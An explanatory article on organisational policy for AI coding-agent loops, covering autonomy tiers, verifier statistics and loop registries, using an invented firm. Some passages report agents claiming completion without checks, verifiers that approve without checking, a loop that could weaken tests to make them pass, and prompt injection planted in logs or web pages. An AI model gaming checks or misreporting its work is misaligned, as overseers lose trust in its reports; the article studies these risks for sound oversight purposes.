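# Organisational policy for AI coding agents: shared spending limits, loop registries and human review

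## Coding-agent loops and why organisations began to regulate them

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits code, runs commands and uses tools to finish a software task. An engineer can run one by hand, typing a request and reading the result, or put it in a loop, a set-up that makes one or more agents repeat cycles of work until they meet a stop condition. Loops often start unattended, on a schedule or after some event. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both include the features needed to build loops.

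Organisational policy for loops is the set of rules a company applies to all the loops its engineers run. It covers how much a loop may do on its own, who tracks which loops exist, how much they may spend in total, who reviews their changes and who acts when a loop goes wrong. A careful engineer working alone has habits that correspond to each rule.

### One cycle of a coding agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the short cycle in which Codex works. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to call a tool, for example to list the files in a directory. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a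 message with no tool request, and control goes back to the user.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same process into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The user can stop the agent at any point by pressing Escape.

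Vendors measure and bill model use in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each query includes the whole conversation so far, so the total amount of data Codex sends grows with the square of the number of queries. If each tool call added 1,000 tokens, the hundredth query would contain about 100,000 tokens, and all hundred queries together about five million. OpenAI reduces the computation needed by reusing earlier results when a new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, and Codex condenses very long conversations. Even so, Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, so the length of a request is a poor guide to its cost.

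### What a loop adds

In *The Coming Loop*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) distinguishes this inner cycle from an outer loop. In the outer loop, a machine takes a task from a queue, attempts it and stops. The surrounding software then determines whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the software continues the session, starts a new one or passes the task to another machine. Ronacher notes that people have built versions of this loop since the early days of Claude Code.

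An outer loop needs a trigger to start it, in place of a person typing. In Anthropic's cloud service, the trigger can be a scheduled time, a call from another program, or an event such as a new pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues can test and review before it joins the shared code). A run is one execution of the loop, from trigger to exit.

A loop also needs saved state, because the model keeps no memory between runs. The loop records what it has tried and what remains, usually in a text file or an issue tracker. IBM's explainer *What is loop engineering?* (Belcic and Stryker, 2026) calls this record the loop's "spine".

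The third part is a verifier: a test, a script or a separate agent that decides whether the work is acceptable. With the goal command in Anthropic's Claude Code, a model checks the user's condition after every turn and starts another turn if the condition is not yet met. The last part is the stop condition, which may be success, a cap on the number of attempts, or both. A loop with a success condition but no cap can keep spending money on a task it will never finish.

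### Four kinds of loop

*Loop engineering*, a guide by Anthropic's Claude Code team, sorts loops by what starts and stops them, and describes what the person hands over in each.

In a turn-based loop, the person still types every prompt, and the agent stops when it judges the task complete or needs more information. The person can, however, have the agent check its own work. For example, an engineer who always opens a changed web page, clicks the new button and looks for errors in the browser console can write those steps into a file, and the agent then performs them before it reports back.

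A goal-based loop also determines when to stop. The person defines "done" and sets a limit, as in Anthropic's example of raising a home page's performance score to 90 in at most five tries. Numerical conditions work well because they leave an agent little room to settle for "good enough".

A time-based loop reruns a prompt at a set interval, so a person doesn't have to start each run. It might check a pull request every five minutes, answer review comments and fix failing checks. In Claude Code, the simplest version stops when the session on the engineer's machine ends, and Anthropic makes its recurring tasks expire after seven days to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. The cloud version continues when the laptop is closed, but runs at most once an hour.

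A proactive loop takes over the prompting from a person. An event or a schedule starts it, and it works through a stream of similar jobs, such as bug reports or software upgrades, with nobody present. Each job ends when it meets its goal, but the loop runs until someone turns it off. Anthropic's example checks a feedback channel every hour, has agents try three solutions to each bug in parallel, and uses another agent to judge the solutions. It runs in a mode where a second model, called a classifier, screens the agents' actions, which replaces most requests for permission.

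Each step in this series removes a point where a person would have looked at the work anyway. Someone who types each prompt will almost certainly notice that an agent is stuck, but with a proactive loop, somebody has to decide to check.

### How loop engineering got its name

The term spread in the first days of June 2026. Software Mansion's *Designing Loops* traces it to a talk on June 2 by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, and a post on June 7 by Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent software OpenClaw. Cherny said that he no longer prompted Claude directly and that his job was "to write loops". Steinberger advised engineers to design loops that prompt their agents. Also on June 7, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) named the practice in *Loop Engineering* and defined it as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. Soon afterwards *Three Key Loops for Building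 Great Software*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called it a "hot buzzphrase".

Osmani's essay is more sceptical than its reception suggests. Osmani warns that token costs vary wildly and that much of the available advice suits people with unlimited budgets. A loop left unattended can also make mistakes that no one is there to notice, and Osmani treats an agent's report that it has finished as a claim that still needs checking. Osmani also worries about two effects on engineers: "comprehension debt", the widening gap between the code that exists and the code anyone understands, and "cognitive surrender", the temptation to stop having an opinion and accept whatever the loop returns.

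The worry about comprehension has some experimental support. *Own the Outer Loop* (Osmani, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which engineers who wrote code through AI scored 50 percent on a comprehension quiz, against 67 percent for those who wrote it themselves. The rest of the evidence is mostly personal experience. Osmani was relying on loops daily by August, but *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) still describes a near miss. An agent had studied competing products and drafted changes to fill the gaps it found, and Osmani almost published them after reading the research but not the code. A closer look showed that the changes would have made the product more complicated for little gain. The essay also warns that the evaluator behind Claude Code's goal command reads only the session transcript to check whether the agent met the stated rules, and does not judge quality.

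Ronacher instead complains that current models tend to respond to each local failure by adding a local defence, and that a loop repeats this until the code looks sturdier but nobody can follow it. Ronacher does find that loops work astonishingly well for translating code between languages, performance experiments and security scanning, where the result is easy to verify or nobody has to maintain it.

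### What changes when many people run loops

The examples from here on use an invented firm and invented figures. The firm has 40 engineers and 12 loops, which can start up to 40 agents at once. One loop checks for failing tests every five minutes and repairs them. Each night, another updates the firm's software dependencies, the outside libraries its code relies on.

*Loop Engineering*, Greyling's collection of open-source templates, includes close models for both. In the template for failing tests, the agent makes the smallest fix it can, sets aside tests that fail at random, and passes the problem to a person after three attempts. In the template for dependencies, the agent installs security patches and minor updates but leaves major versions to a person.

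Costs are the first thing to go unnoticed. A loop scheduled every five minutes can run up to 288 times a day. Suppose the test-repair loop meets a test it cannot fix and, because of a set-up mistake, does not save its count of attempts between runs. Each run stays within the limit of three attempts, but the loop makes up to 864 attempts by the next day. An engineer watching that session would notice. Claude Code has commands that show recent use and the tokens consumed by a goal and by each agent, but they are meant for tracking one person's work. Anthropic counts the runs of a cloud scheduled task against the account of the individual who created it, so twelve loops in twelve accounts can each look modest even when their total use is large.

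Loops also interfere with one another. Osmani compares two agents writing to one file with two engineers who change the same lines without talking, and recommends giving each agent its own working copy of the code. That prevents agents from overwriting one another, but loops with incompatible aims can still undo each other's work. At the invented firm, the nightly loop upgrades a library and breaks a test that its own verifier did not cover. Within minutes, the test-repair loop restores the old version as the smallest fix, and the tests pass. The following night, the first loop finds the outdated library and upgrades it again. Both loops meet their stop conditions every time, and the firm pays for the same two changes until a person notices the pattern.

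The engineer who built the nightly loop may later change teams or leave the firm. Cloud scheduled tasks belong to one person's account and are not shared with colleagues, and the commits and messages they produce carry that person's name. If the engineer has only changed teams, the loop keeps running under the name of someone who no longer thinks about it. If the engineer has left and the firm has cut the connection to GitHub, the service that hosts its code, the loop skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns off. Colleagues may assume the updates are still arriving. The run history is of limited help while the loop is running, because Anthropic uses "Succeeded" to mean that a session ended without a reported failure, whether or not the agent did the work.

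A faulty loop raises the same problem, with less time to solve it. A colleague who sees bad pull requests appearing under an absent engineer's name has no obvious way to stop that loop alone. The owner of the company's Anthropic account has a switch that stops every member's scheduled tasks at once. Someone has to know this switch exists, have the authority to use it, and judge whether one bad loop justifies halting the others.

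TrueFoundry describes the result as automation sprawl that "nobody can inventory", with loops running on laptops and passwords and access keys stored in the loops' scheduling files. The company offers a managed platform, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the ownership rules in Anthropic's own documentation make it easy to believe.

### From personal habits to organisational controls

An engineer running one loop already does most of what a policy requires, informally and from memory. The table lists each of these habits beside the company-wide control that serves the same purpose.

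| Habit of one engineer | Where it fails in a company | Organisational control |
|---|---|---|
| Watching token use | Nobody sees the total | Shared spending limit: a ceiling on model costs that several people, teams or loops draw on together |
| Remembering what is running | The memory leaves with the person | Loop registry: a record of which loops exist, who owns them, what they may do and whether they are running |
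| Reading the changes | Agents produce more than their owners can read | Review gate: a point at which work cannot continue until a named person approves it |
| Pressing stop | The person with the button may be absent | Incident playbook: written steps with named roles, including who uses the kill switch, a control that stops loops from outside |

Watching agents closely is the habit that scales worst. Osmani typically runs at most about five agents at a time. At that rate, the invented firm's 40 agents would occupy eight engineers who did little else, and the nightly loop runs while all of them are asleep. Osmani copes by delegating documentation and test coverage freely and watching anything that touches authentication, security or money. A company that writes down such a division of work has begun to define autonomy tiers, which are classes of loops that it allows the same degree of independent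 action.

Greyling's *Fleet Engineering* uses four layers to show where these controls belong. Context is what the model sees in a single query. The harness determines how one run executes; Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* defines it as all the code, configuration and execution logic around the model. The loop keeps work going over time. The fleet, the top layer, is the whole population of agents and loops, and concerns how an organisation governs them together. It has seven elements, which are a registry, identity, permissions, a shared inbox for approvals, an audit trail, budgets, and "sovereign control", which includes the kill switch. For every action, the organisation should be able to answer "Which agent did it, with what authority, against what task, evidenced by what?"

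The default settings of a cloud scheduled task already make that test hard to pass. Its commits carry the engineer's GitHub name, which does not show whether the engineer or a loop made the change, or which loop. Greyling recommends that a company start with the registry and permissions, before it allows loops to act unattended, and add shared budgets later.

Greyling's scheme is one practitioner's proposal, published with free tools for trying it, and other writers divide the subject differently. Osmani calls many loops running at once a "factory" and draws a single boundary around it. Agents do the work inside, and people are responsible for what crosses the boundary. Anthropic's seven-day expiry, usage commands and company-wide switch are product features available to any customer on the right plan, but a company still has to decide who monitors usage and who may use the switch. Greyling's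 layers are useful mainly for finding such gaps. For example, a budget for the whole fleet works only if the harness can refuse the next query when the money runs out.

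## Sorting loops into autonomy tiers

The invented firm sorts its loops into three autonomy tiers. A report-only loop reads code, logs and issues, and writes down what it finds. An assisted loop also edits code in its own working copy, but a named person approves each change before it reaches anything other people use. An unattended loop carries out its permitted actions with no one watching, and people step in only at fixed review gates or when the loop escalates a problem. The tier doesn't depend on the time of day, so a loop that drafts changes at three in the morning and leaves them for an engineer to approve is assisted.

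There is little public evidence that organisations sort loops this way. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering: Building Blocks, Adoption, and Impact*, searched 36,487 open-source repositories and confirmed autonomous loops in 217 of them. None of the 256 repositories they inspected closely declared an autonomy level for its loops, although 101 had a limit on spending or turns and 76 had a verifier. The search would miss any tiers that a company keeps in an internal document. The scales below are all proposals by practitioners and researchers, and nobody has yet shown that sorting loops by them reduces harm.

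### What the existing scales measure

Greyling's readiness levels grade a project's set-up. At L0 the team has only written down what it intends, at L1 its loops report, at L2 they make fixes that a verifier checks, and at L3 they can run unattended, with human gates. The firm's tiers correspond roughly to L1, L2 and L3. Greyling's *loop-audit* tool scores a project from 0 to 100 by looking for parts such as a state file, a verifier, a budget and a run log. L3 also requires proof that the loop has been running. The tool does not check how often the verifier was right, so a high score shows only that the parts are in place and in use.

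*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) starts from a ladder by the software engineer Steve Yegge, which gives developers one number for how far they have moved to working with AI. Osmani argues that this number combines agency, which is how far an agent proceeds without a person, with orchestration, which is how many agents run and who coordinates them. Osmani describes six levels. The agent makes suggestions at level 0, acts but asks before anything consequential at level 1, takes on a bounded task at level 2, and works towards a measurable goal at level 3. Level 4 adds parallel agents, and level 5 adds a manager agent that assigns work and calls a person only for exceptions.

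These levels still form a single scale, and the top two mostly measure orchestration. Ten agents that only read code in parallel would be at level 4, above a single level 3 agent that keeps rewriting the payment system until a test passes. A company that wants to use Osmani's scale to assess risk should record both axes.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) grades the user's role instead. From level 1 to level 5, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and agency as the capacity to act, which depends partly on tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. Osmani uses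 "agency" to mean nearly what the paper calls autonomy, so the two schemes conflict in vocabulary as well as numbering.

Several scales borrow from the car industry's levels of driving automation, which run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car does. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, sketches six such levels for discussion at the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body Reavis heads. At Reavis's level 2, a person approves a whole plan and the AI then carries it out. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) also makes the comparison with cars, but its level 2 is a tool like GitHub Copilot generating a block of code from a description.

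Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* is a table for security teams, with one row for each workflow. A team sets a separate level for each of five classes of action (reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting) instead of one level for the whole system. The levels run from L0, where a person does all the work, to L4, where the AI acts alone and a person audits it later. Zeltser says the biggest jump in authority is from L2, where a person approves every action, to L3, where the AI acts by itself within set limits. Each row also lists an accountable person, the gate, the remaining risk, and the events and date that reopen the decision.

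An agent's autonomy can also depend on the environment it is working in. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out such rules for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. These agents may read anything in their scope without approval. They may also open pull requests without approval, because a person reviews and merges those that affect production, the live system. Direct changes are automatic in development, trigger a notification in staging, where teams rehearse releases, and need approval in production. Deletions need approval in development and staging, and the system refuses them in production. The design has some appeal for coding loops because most companies already separate these environments, but Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well it works.

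Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, specify the evidence required at each of five autonomy levels. At L2, for example, an agent may edit code without step-by-step approval if every claim of completion has either an independent check or an explicit warning. At L4, it may merge and deploy within a policy if the organisation can replay its records and every change carries signed proof of its origin.

The table shows what happens to one number across these schemes.

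| Scale | What it grades | What "level 3" means |
|---|---|---|
| Greyling | Readiness of a project's set-up | Loops can run unattended, with human gates |
| Osmani | Agency, then orchestration | One agent works until it meets a measurable condition |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The agent leads and consults the user on direction |
| Reavis | Who decides on actions | The AI decides within boundaries and escalates the rest |
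| Zeltser | When a person checks each class of action | The AI acts within limits, and a person handles exceptions |
| Khan and K S | Permissions and the evidence behind them | Several agents build on one another's work, and a person samples audits |

Level 3 is the highest level on Greyling's scale but the middle one on Feng and colleagues', where the agent still depends on regular feedback from its user. A manager who approves "level 3" with one scale in mind could authorise something quite different from what an engineer using the other intends. The safest remedy is to name tiers in words and list what each one permits. Reavis wonders whether three levels could replace six, and for a firm with 12 loops they probably could.

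### Four tests for choosing a tier

Osmani asks how quickly we will know that an agent is wrong, how cleanly we can undo what it did, and what would prove it right. The answers are a better guide to risk than any level number. A loop should not act alone if its errors surface slowly, the damage is hard to reverse, and the only evidence is the agent's own summary. A company also needs to ask what the loop can access.

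How quickly someone needs to notice an error depends on how fast the damage spreads. A bad commit on an unused branch can wait a week, while a bad change to a live service may do harm within minutes. In 45 sessions from one developer's work with a coding agent, Khan and K S counted 195 returns after more than half an hour of inactivity, with a median gap of two and a half hours. An error could easily go unnoticed for that long without an alarm that calls someone back sooner.

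Zeltser classifies an action by whether the agent could reverse every change the action makes, in the same system, with its existing permissions and without a saved copy. If it could, the action is a write. If even one change fails this test, the action is a deletion. Cutting a computer off from the network is a write because the agent can reconnect it, while killing a process is a deletion because the contents of its memory are lost. A backup does not change the class, since it may be missing when someone needs it, but it can justify a higher level of autonomy for that class.

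Version control makes a code change easy to undo before the code runs, but reverting the change later doesn't undo what the code has already done. For example, reverting a faulty billing change doesn't refund the customers it has already charged.

Much of the difficulty lies in the evidence test. Software Mansion sorts work by how easily something other than the agent can check it. A repair to a failing test can run unattended if the change is clean and the attempts are capped. Dependency updates usually can too, with review before merging. An open-ended feature cannot, because only a person can judge whether it is good. The name of a task can be misleading. Osmani points out that a rewrite of a payment engine with strong tests and a clean way to undo it can support more autonomy than automated documentation with no authoritative source to check it against.

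Khan and K S measured how often such evidence is missing. They estimate that 23.4 percent of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95 percent confidence interval 17.1 to 35.7 percent). Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the claim of completion. The data come from one developer and one product, so the rates will differ elsewhere. They may also understate the problem, because the prototype detected whether a check had run but not whether it had passed.

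The last test, reach, covers the systems, data and credentials available to the loop. An agent can mistake text it reads for instructions. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting commands in log files, tickets or web pages. Podala Narasimha therefore assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and asks what the surrounding system would still prevent. A session is most dangerous when it reads untrusted material, has access to secrets or privileged actions, and can communicate with the outside or change things. Removing any one of these three capabilities sharply limits the damage.

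Apache Magpie's *spec driven development* guide tells users to run the project's unattended loop only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network. The sandbox also contains no credentials for writing to GitHub, so any attempt by the agent to push code fails. Reavis argues more generally that a rule confining an AI to development systems means little if the AI has working credentials for production.

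The worst of the four answers should decide the tier, because fast detection helps little if nobody can reverse the damage. The team can often improve the worst answer by removing a permission or adding a check, which is usually better than arguing over the loop's tier.

### Why a tier belongs to a loop

All of these tests depend on more than the model. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an example agent that has the same model, tools and request at all five of their levels, with only the user's role changing. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it has to consult someone before each step, and a weak one can safely work alone on a narrow task.

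A company should therefore approve a particular loop, with its task, permissions, verifier and environment, rather than approve a model for all unattended work. Two loops could use the same model and belong in different tiers because only one can merge code. Copying a trusted loop to a new repository also requires a new decision, since the tests there may be worse.

Shared accounts can defeat a tier's limits. Zeltser warns that if one agent works in several workflows under a single identity, the broadest set of permissions applies to all of them, and recommends a separate identity for each workflow. Delegation can also bypass the limits, so a loop that is allowed to draft messages but not send them should not be able to pass a draft to a second agent that sends it.

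The firm treats a loop's tier as the upper limit on its autonomy and records the detailed permissions with it in the loop registry. An unattended loop may therefore still need approval for some actions. This addresses Reavis's question of whether one system can have different levels of autonomy for different things.

### Rules for promotion

Greyling and Software Mansion both advise starting with a loop that only reports. Its mistakes do little harm, and engineers learn whether its findings are good. Software Mansion then recommends adding one permission at a time, for example letting the loop open draft branches before it opens pull requests, and letting it suggest changes in comments before it alters anything shared. Osmani similarly recommends changing one dimension at a time. If a loop gains a new permission and ten more agents in the same week, nobody can tell which caused the next problem.

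Someone also has to approve each step. Reavis proposes that a business owner could approve level 1, but level 2 would need a manager and the security team, level 3 a review board, and level 4 an executive who accepts the risk in writing. Reviews would also become more frequent, from yearly at level 1 to perhaps weekly at level 4. Zeltser leaves the decision to promote a loop to the accountable person named in its row, who has to rely on the loop's track record.

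It is less clear how long that record should be. Greyling advises moving to L3 "only after the verifier has been right for a week". Zeltser's sample rows, whose values are invented, mostly require a clean quarter. Both rules set a length of time, but the number of decisions someone has checked is what matters.

Suppose the firm's test-repair loop proposes ten repairs each working day, and over one week people confirm that the verifier judged all 50 correctly. If the verifier errs with probability *p* on each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For 50 decisions, the bound is 5.8 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, or 6 percent here.

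So a verifier could go a week without an error and still get about one decision in 17 wrong over time. At 50 repairs a week, it would make roughly three wrong decisions every week after promotion. The firm needs about 300 checked decisions without an error to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 1 percent. A single error among the first 50 would raise the bound to about 9 percent.

The nightly dependency loop shows why elapsed time is a poor measure of reliability. The loop runs seven times a week, and seven correct decisions leave an upper bound of 35 percent on its error rate. Even a quarter without errors, about 90 runs, only lowers that bound to 3 percent.

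Assuming that the runs are independent is also generous. Most of the test-repair loop's runs have nothing to fix, and a hundred attempts at the same broken test are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

Counting successes is also misleading because a verifier that approved everything would have a perfect record for the week if the agent happened to make no mistakes. Lulla and colleagues note that practitioners call a verifier that approves work without really checking it "verifier theater". The firm should therefore mix in some repairs that it knows to be bad and count how many the verifier rejects. Someone also has to check the verifier's decisions by judging the repairs before seeing its answers. Khan and K S tested their own software for detecting checks this way. The first version got only 20 of 30 sampled cases right, and the fourth got 25 of 30 in the same category.

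Greyling's week is still a reasonable minimum for finding obvious faults, but it can't establish that errors are rare. Whether they need to be rare depends on the other tests. A 6 percent error rate may be tolerable for draft pull requests that a person will read, but reckless for changes that go straight to customers.

### Expiry and demotion

A loop is promoted on evidence about a particular set-up, which can later change. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. A new model, tool or environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer then has to renew it, though minor updates go through a quicker procedure. Zeltser likewise reopens the promotion decision after a significant change to the model, even if the loop's record is spotless, because that record is from the old model.

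Incidents can also trigger demotion. In one of Zeltser's sample rows, an agent turns off unused firewall rules by itself until the first outage traced to it, after which approval is required again. Khan and K S propose automatic demotion when a measure such as the share of unchecked edits passes a threshold, but their software does not yet enforce anything.

Expiry dates are needed because people miss triggers. When a row in Zeltser's matrix expires, every permission above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it. Work can continue, but a person has to approve each action. This inconvenience is meant to prompt the owner to review the loop or retire it. At the firm, an expired unattended loop becomes an assisted one.

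If a loop had to start over with every new model, frequent model releases could keep it from ever being promoted. The firm can shorten the process by saving its checked repairs, including the bad ones, and rerunning the verifier on them whenever the model changes. A set of 300 cases might take six weeks to collect but only an afternoon to replay. Replaying them would not reveal new kinds of mistake by the agent, so the firm still keeps the loop in the assisted tier for the first week with a new model.

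### Classifying the firm's two loops

Zeltser recommends recording how a workflow runs today rather than how the team intends it to run. By that standard, both of the firm's loops are already unattended. Each merges its own changes, which is how one could upgrade a library every night and the other could restore the old version.

Errors by the test-repair loop are slow to surface because the usual sign of an error is a failing test, and the loop exists to make failing tests pass. It could weaken the test or bring back a library with a known security hole, and the tests would still pass. A repair is easy to undo until the next release. The evidence that a repair is sound can be good if the verifier runs the full set of tests and rejects any repair that edits a test or the list of dependencies. The loop has limited reach because it can write to only one repository and holds no production credentials.

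The firm withdraws the loop's permission to merge and to change dependencies, which also ends its conflict with the nightly loop. After a report-only week, the loop enters the assisted tier, where an engineer approves each repair. These approvals also serve as the record of checked decisions, so collecting the evidence takes little extra work. At ten repairs a day, it takes 30 working days to reach 300. If the verifier makes no errors and also catches the planted bad repairs, the firm lets the loop open pull requests without asking. The loop is then unattended, but its merges must still pass a review gate, and its promotion expires after six months.

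The dependency loop does worse on every test. A subtle fault in a new library version may take weeks to appear. Restoring the old version number is easy, but a malicious package could copy the firm's access keys while it installs, and no later change would undo that. The verifier has already missed one broken test. The loop also has to read strangers' release notes and download and run their code, and it currently does all this with write access to the repository.

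Here the firm follows Apache Magpie's approach and moves the loop into a sandbox without credentials. For now, the loop only reports available updates. Once its verifier runs the full test suite, the loop can prepare security patches and minor updates as an assisted loop, and an engineer turns the approved ones into pull requests. Collecting 300 nightly decisions would take about ten months, so the firm has no plans to promote the loop further.

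This is stricter than the published advice. Greyling's project generally recommends a report-only first week, but its table of patterns starts the templates for both of these jobs at L2 and limits the dependency template to patches. Starting lower seems justified because the firm's loops have already undone each other's work without anyone noticing.

### When tiers become badges

Ranking loops by autonomy encourages people to seek the higher tiers. The first of Osmani's four anti-patterns is "autonomy as status", in which teams treat a high level as proof of ability and give agents more freedom than their checks support. A measure of how much work is delegated can also easily become a judgement of the person, as in Yegge's ladder, which ranks developers by their use of AI. An engineer whose loop is in the lowest tier might reasonably worry that it reflects badly on them.

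Osmani's remedy is to praise people who choose the right level. That is good advice, but it depends on managers remembering it. The policy can help by giving each loop its own tier, making that tier expire by default and requiring more frequent reviews at higher tiers, so that promotion creates work for the team that wants it. Managers should also avoid targets such as the share of loops that run unattended. Osmani suggests more useful measures, including how often people have to redo accepted work at each level and how many defects get through.

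In Osmani's other anti-patterns, a loop's recorded tier doesn't match how it actually runs. In "permission laundering", people grow tired of approving requests and grant far more access than the task needs. In "summary substitution", they read the agent's account of its work instead of the tests and the changes. In "fleet cosplay", many agents run in parallel, but a person still coordinates every dependency by hand. An outsider could detect all three by comparing the recorded tier with the loop's actual permissions and the evidence its reviewers saw.

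Tiers are probably worth keeping, even if some people treat them as a status symbol. Replacing them with a list of permissions for each loop would remove the status symbol, but with Zeltser's five classes of action, the firm's 12 loops would have up to 60 separate permission levels. An engineer called out at night needs to know quickly whether a loop was supposed to be acting alone, and the tier shows this in a word.

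## Keeping a registry of running loops

The loop registry records each loop's tier where an engineer called out at night will look for it. Most of the later controls also depend on the registry, since a company cannot budget for, review or stop a loop it doesn't know about.

### Four questions about one commit

Greyling's accountability test consists of questions about the agent, its authority, its task and the evidence. On the night the invented firm's test-repair loop restored an old version of a library, the commit carried only an engineer's name, so a colleague who found it could not have identified even the agent.

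A label for the loop would help but wouldn't quite be enough to identify an individual agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each instance a persistent identifier so that investigators can tell otherwise identical agents apart. The firm's 12 loops can start up to 40 agents, so every commit now carries the loop's identifier, the run number and the agent's number within that run.

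A colleague can use the loop's identifier to look up its purpose, permissions and owner in the registry. Evidence, such as test results, stays in the run log. Agent Axiom's *Agent Inventory, Registry, and Sprawl Control* (2026), a chapter of a practitioner's handbook, makes the same distinction, with logs preserving what happened and the registry tying it to a named system and an accountable owner.

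The colleague also needs to know which permissions were in force that night, since they may have changed. The firm therefore keeps its registry as a text file under version control, where every change has a date, an author and an approver.

### Inventory, registry and catalogue

An inventory lists every loop a search finds, approved or not, while a registry lists the loops the company has approved and the terms of each approval. Agent Axiom's *Registry operations handbook* recommends both, even for small programmes. A company that keeps only a registry tends to underestimate local experiments, and one that keeps only an inventory has no record of which loops it has approved.

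A catalogue holds reusable designs, such as Greyling's template for dependency updates. One design may have several running loops or none. People often call a catalogue a registry too. *Building an Agent Expert Registry for Your Engineering Team* (Hingel, 2026) uses the word for a collection of shared agent configurations. Greyling uses it for the record of agents and their owners, but also for the file that indexes the project's design patterns. A manager who hears that the company has a registry should ask whether it shows which loops are currently running.

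### How many organisations keep one

About half of organisations kept some record of their AI agents, according to a survey described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). A real-time registry or inventory was in place at 21 percent, while 32 percent had records that were not real-time. Another 32 percent planned to build a registry or inventory within a year, 8 percent had none and 9 percent were unsure. Only 28 percent could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments.

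A second survey suggests that many organisations overestimate how well they can see their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) questioned 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 68 percent were highly confident in their view of their agents, yet 82 percent had discovered an unknown agent in the past year. Some of these discoveries may reflect good practice, since organisations that search for agents will find more of them. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation and scripting environments (51 percent), while 40 percent named workflows that developers had created.

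Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned the first survey. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents, commissioned the second and helped write its questions. Both surveys cover AI agents of every kind, so the share of companies that keep a registry of coding loops is unknown.

Practitioners seem to want a registry. Nearly all of those interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed that oversight has to start with a record of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

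### What an entry contains

*Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists six things to track: an identifier, lifecycle state, owner, dependencies, capabilities and operational metadata. Agent Axiom's minimal record has 14 items, including who owns runs that have paused for approval. Another practitioner's proposal, *Agent Registry*, includes an escalation path, the date of the last review, and both a team and an individual as owner. These recommendations are for agents in general. The firm adapts them to loops and adds a deputy, a spending account, a stop method and an expiry date.

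The table shows what each field is for, with a complete invented entry for the nightly dependency loop, which for now only reports available updates.

| Field | Use | Nightly dependency loop |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Connects commits, bills and logs to the entry | dep-update-nightly |
| State | Shows whether the loop may run | Active |
| Owner and deputy | Gives colleagues someone to call, and a second person if the first is away | Ines Moreau; deputy Jonas Lind (both platform team) |
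| Purpose | Exposes duplicates and work outside the loop's job | Report available updates to outside libraries |
| Trigger | Shows how often the loop should run | Daily at 02:00, from the firm's job scheduler |
| Tier | Sets the upper limit on autonomy | Report-only |
| Repositories and tools | Shows the loop's reach and possible collisions | Reads a copy of the main repository, the package index and release notes; writes only its report |
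| Credentials | Tells people what to revoke | None in the sandbox; a proxy outside it adds the loop's own model key |
| Spending account | Shows whose budget pays | Platform team, under the loop's identifier |
| Verifier | Shows what counts as acceptable work | A script confirms that each reported version exists; the full test suite must be in place before promotion |
| Stop method | Lets a stranger stop the loop | Disable the job in the scheduler, then shut down the sandbox; the on-call engineer may do both |
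| Last run | Exposes loops that have died or run too often | 4 December 2026, 02:00; finished, six updates reported |
| Expiry date | Forces a decision to renew or retire | 1 June 2027 |

The credentials field lists the names of the keys and where the firm stores them, but never the keys themselves, so that someone who steals the registry doesn't also get the keys.

The owner is accountable for what the loop does, including changes the owner never saw. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes assigning accountability in advance, to roles such as system owner or approver, because it may be impossible to identify one decisive actor after a failure. AWS adds that responders then don't have to search for the right person. Listing only a team name would be weaker, since each member can assume someone else is watching.

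### The life of an entry

AWS divides an agent's life into five stages: development, pilot, production, deprecated and decommissioned. Agent Axiom adds "proposed" at the start and "restricted" for agents with reduced powers. The firm has 12 loops and needs only four states: proposed, active, paused and retired.

An engineer proposes a new entry by opening a pull request against the registry file, but first searches for an existing loop that already does the job. AWS's *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units* requires this search because separate teams tend to build the same agent without knowing it.

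The platform lead then checks the entry's tier and permissions before approving it. AWS would send an agent to a central council only if the agent can change data outside its own business unit or if its failure could affect other units or outsiders. Agents confined to one team don't need this review, but they still need a registry entry and an owner. The firm has no business units, but it follows the same principle by automatically approving any complete entry for a report-only loop without write access.

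Once the loop is active, the scheduler fills in the "last run" field. Changing the model, tools, credentials or repository reopens the approval, for the reasons that apply to the loop's tier, but correcting a typo in the purpose field does not.

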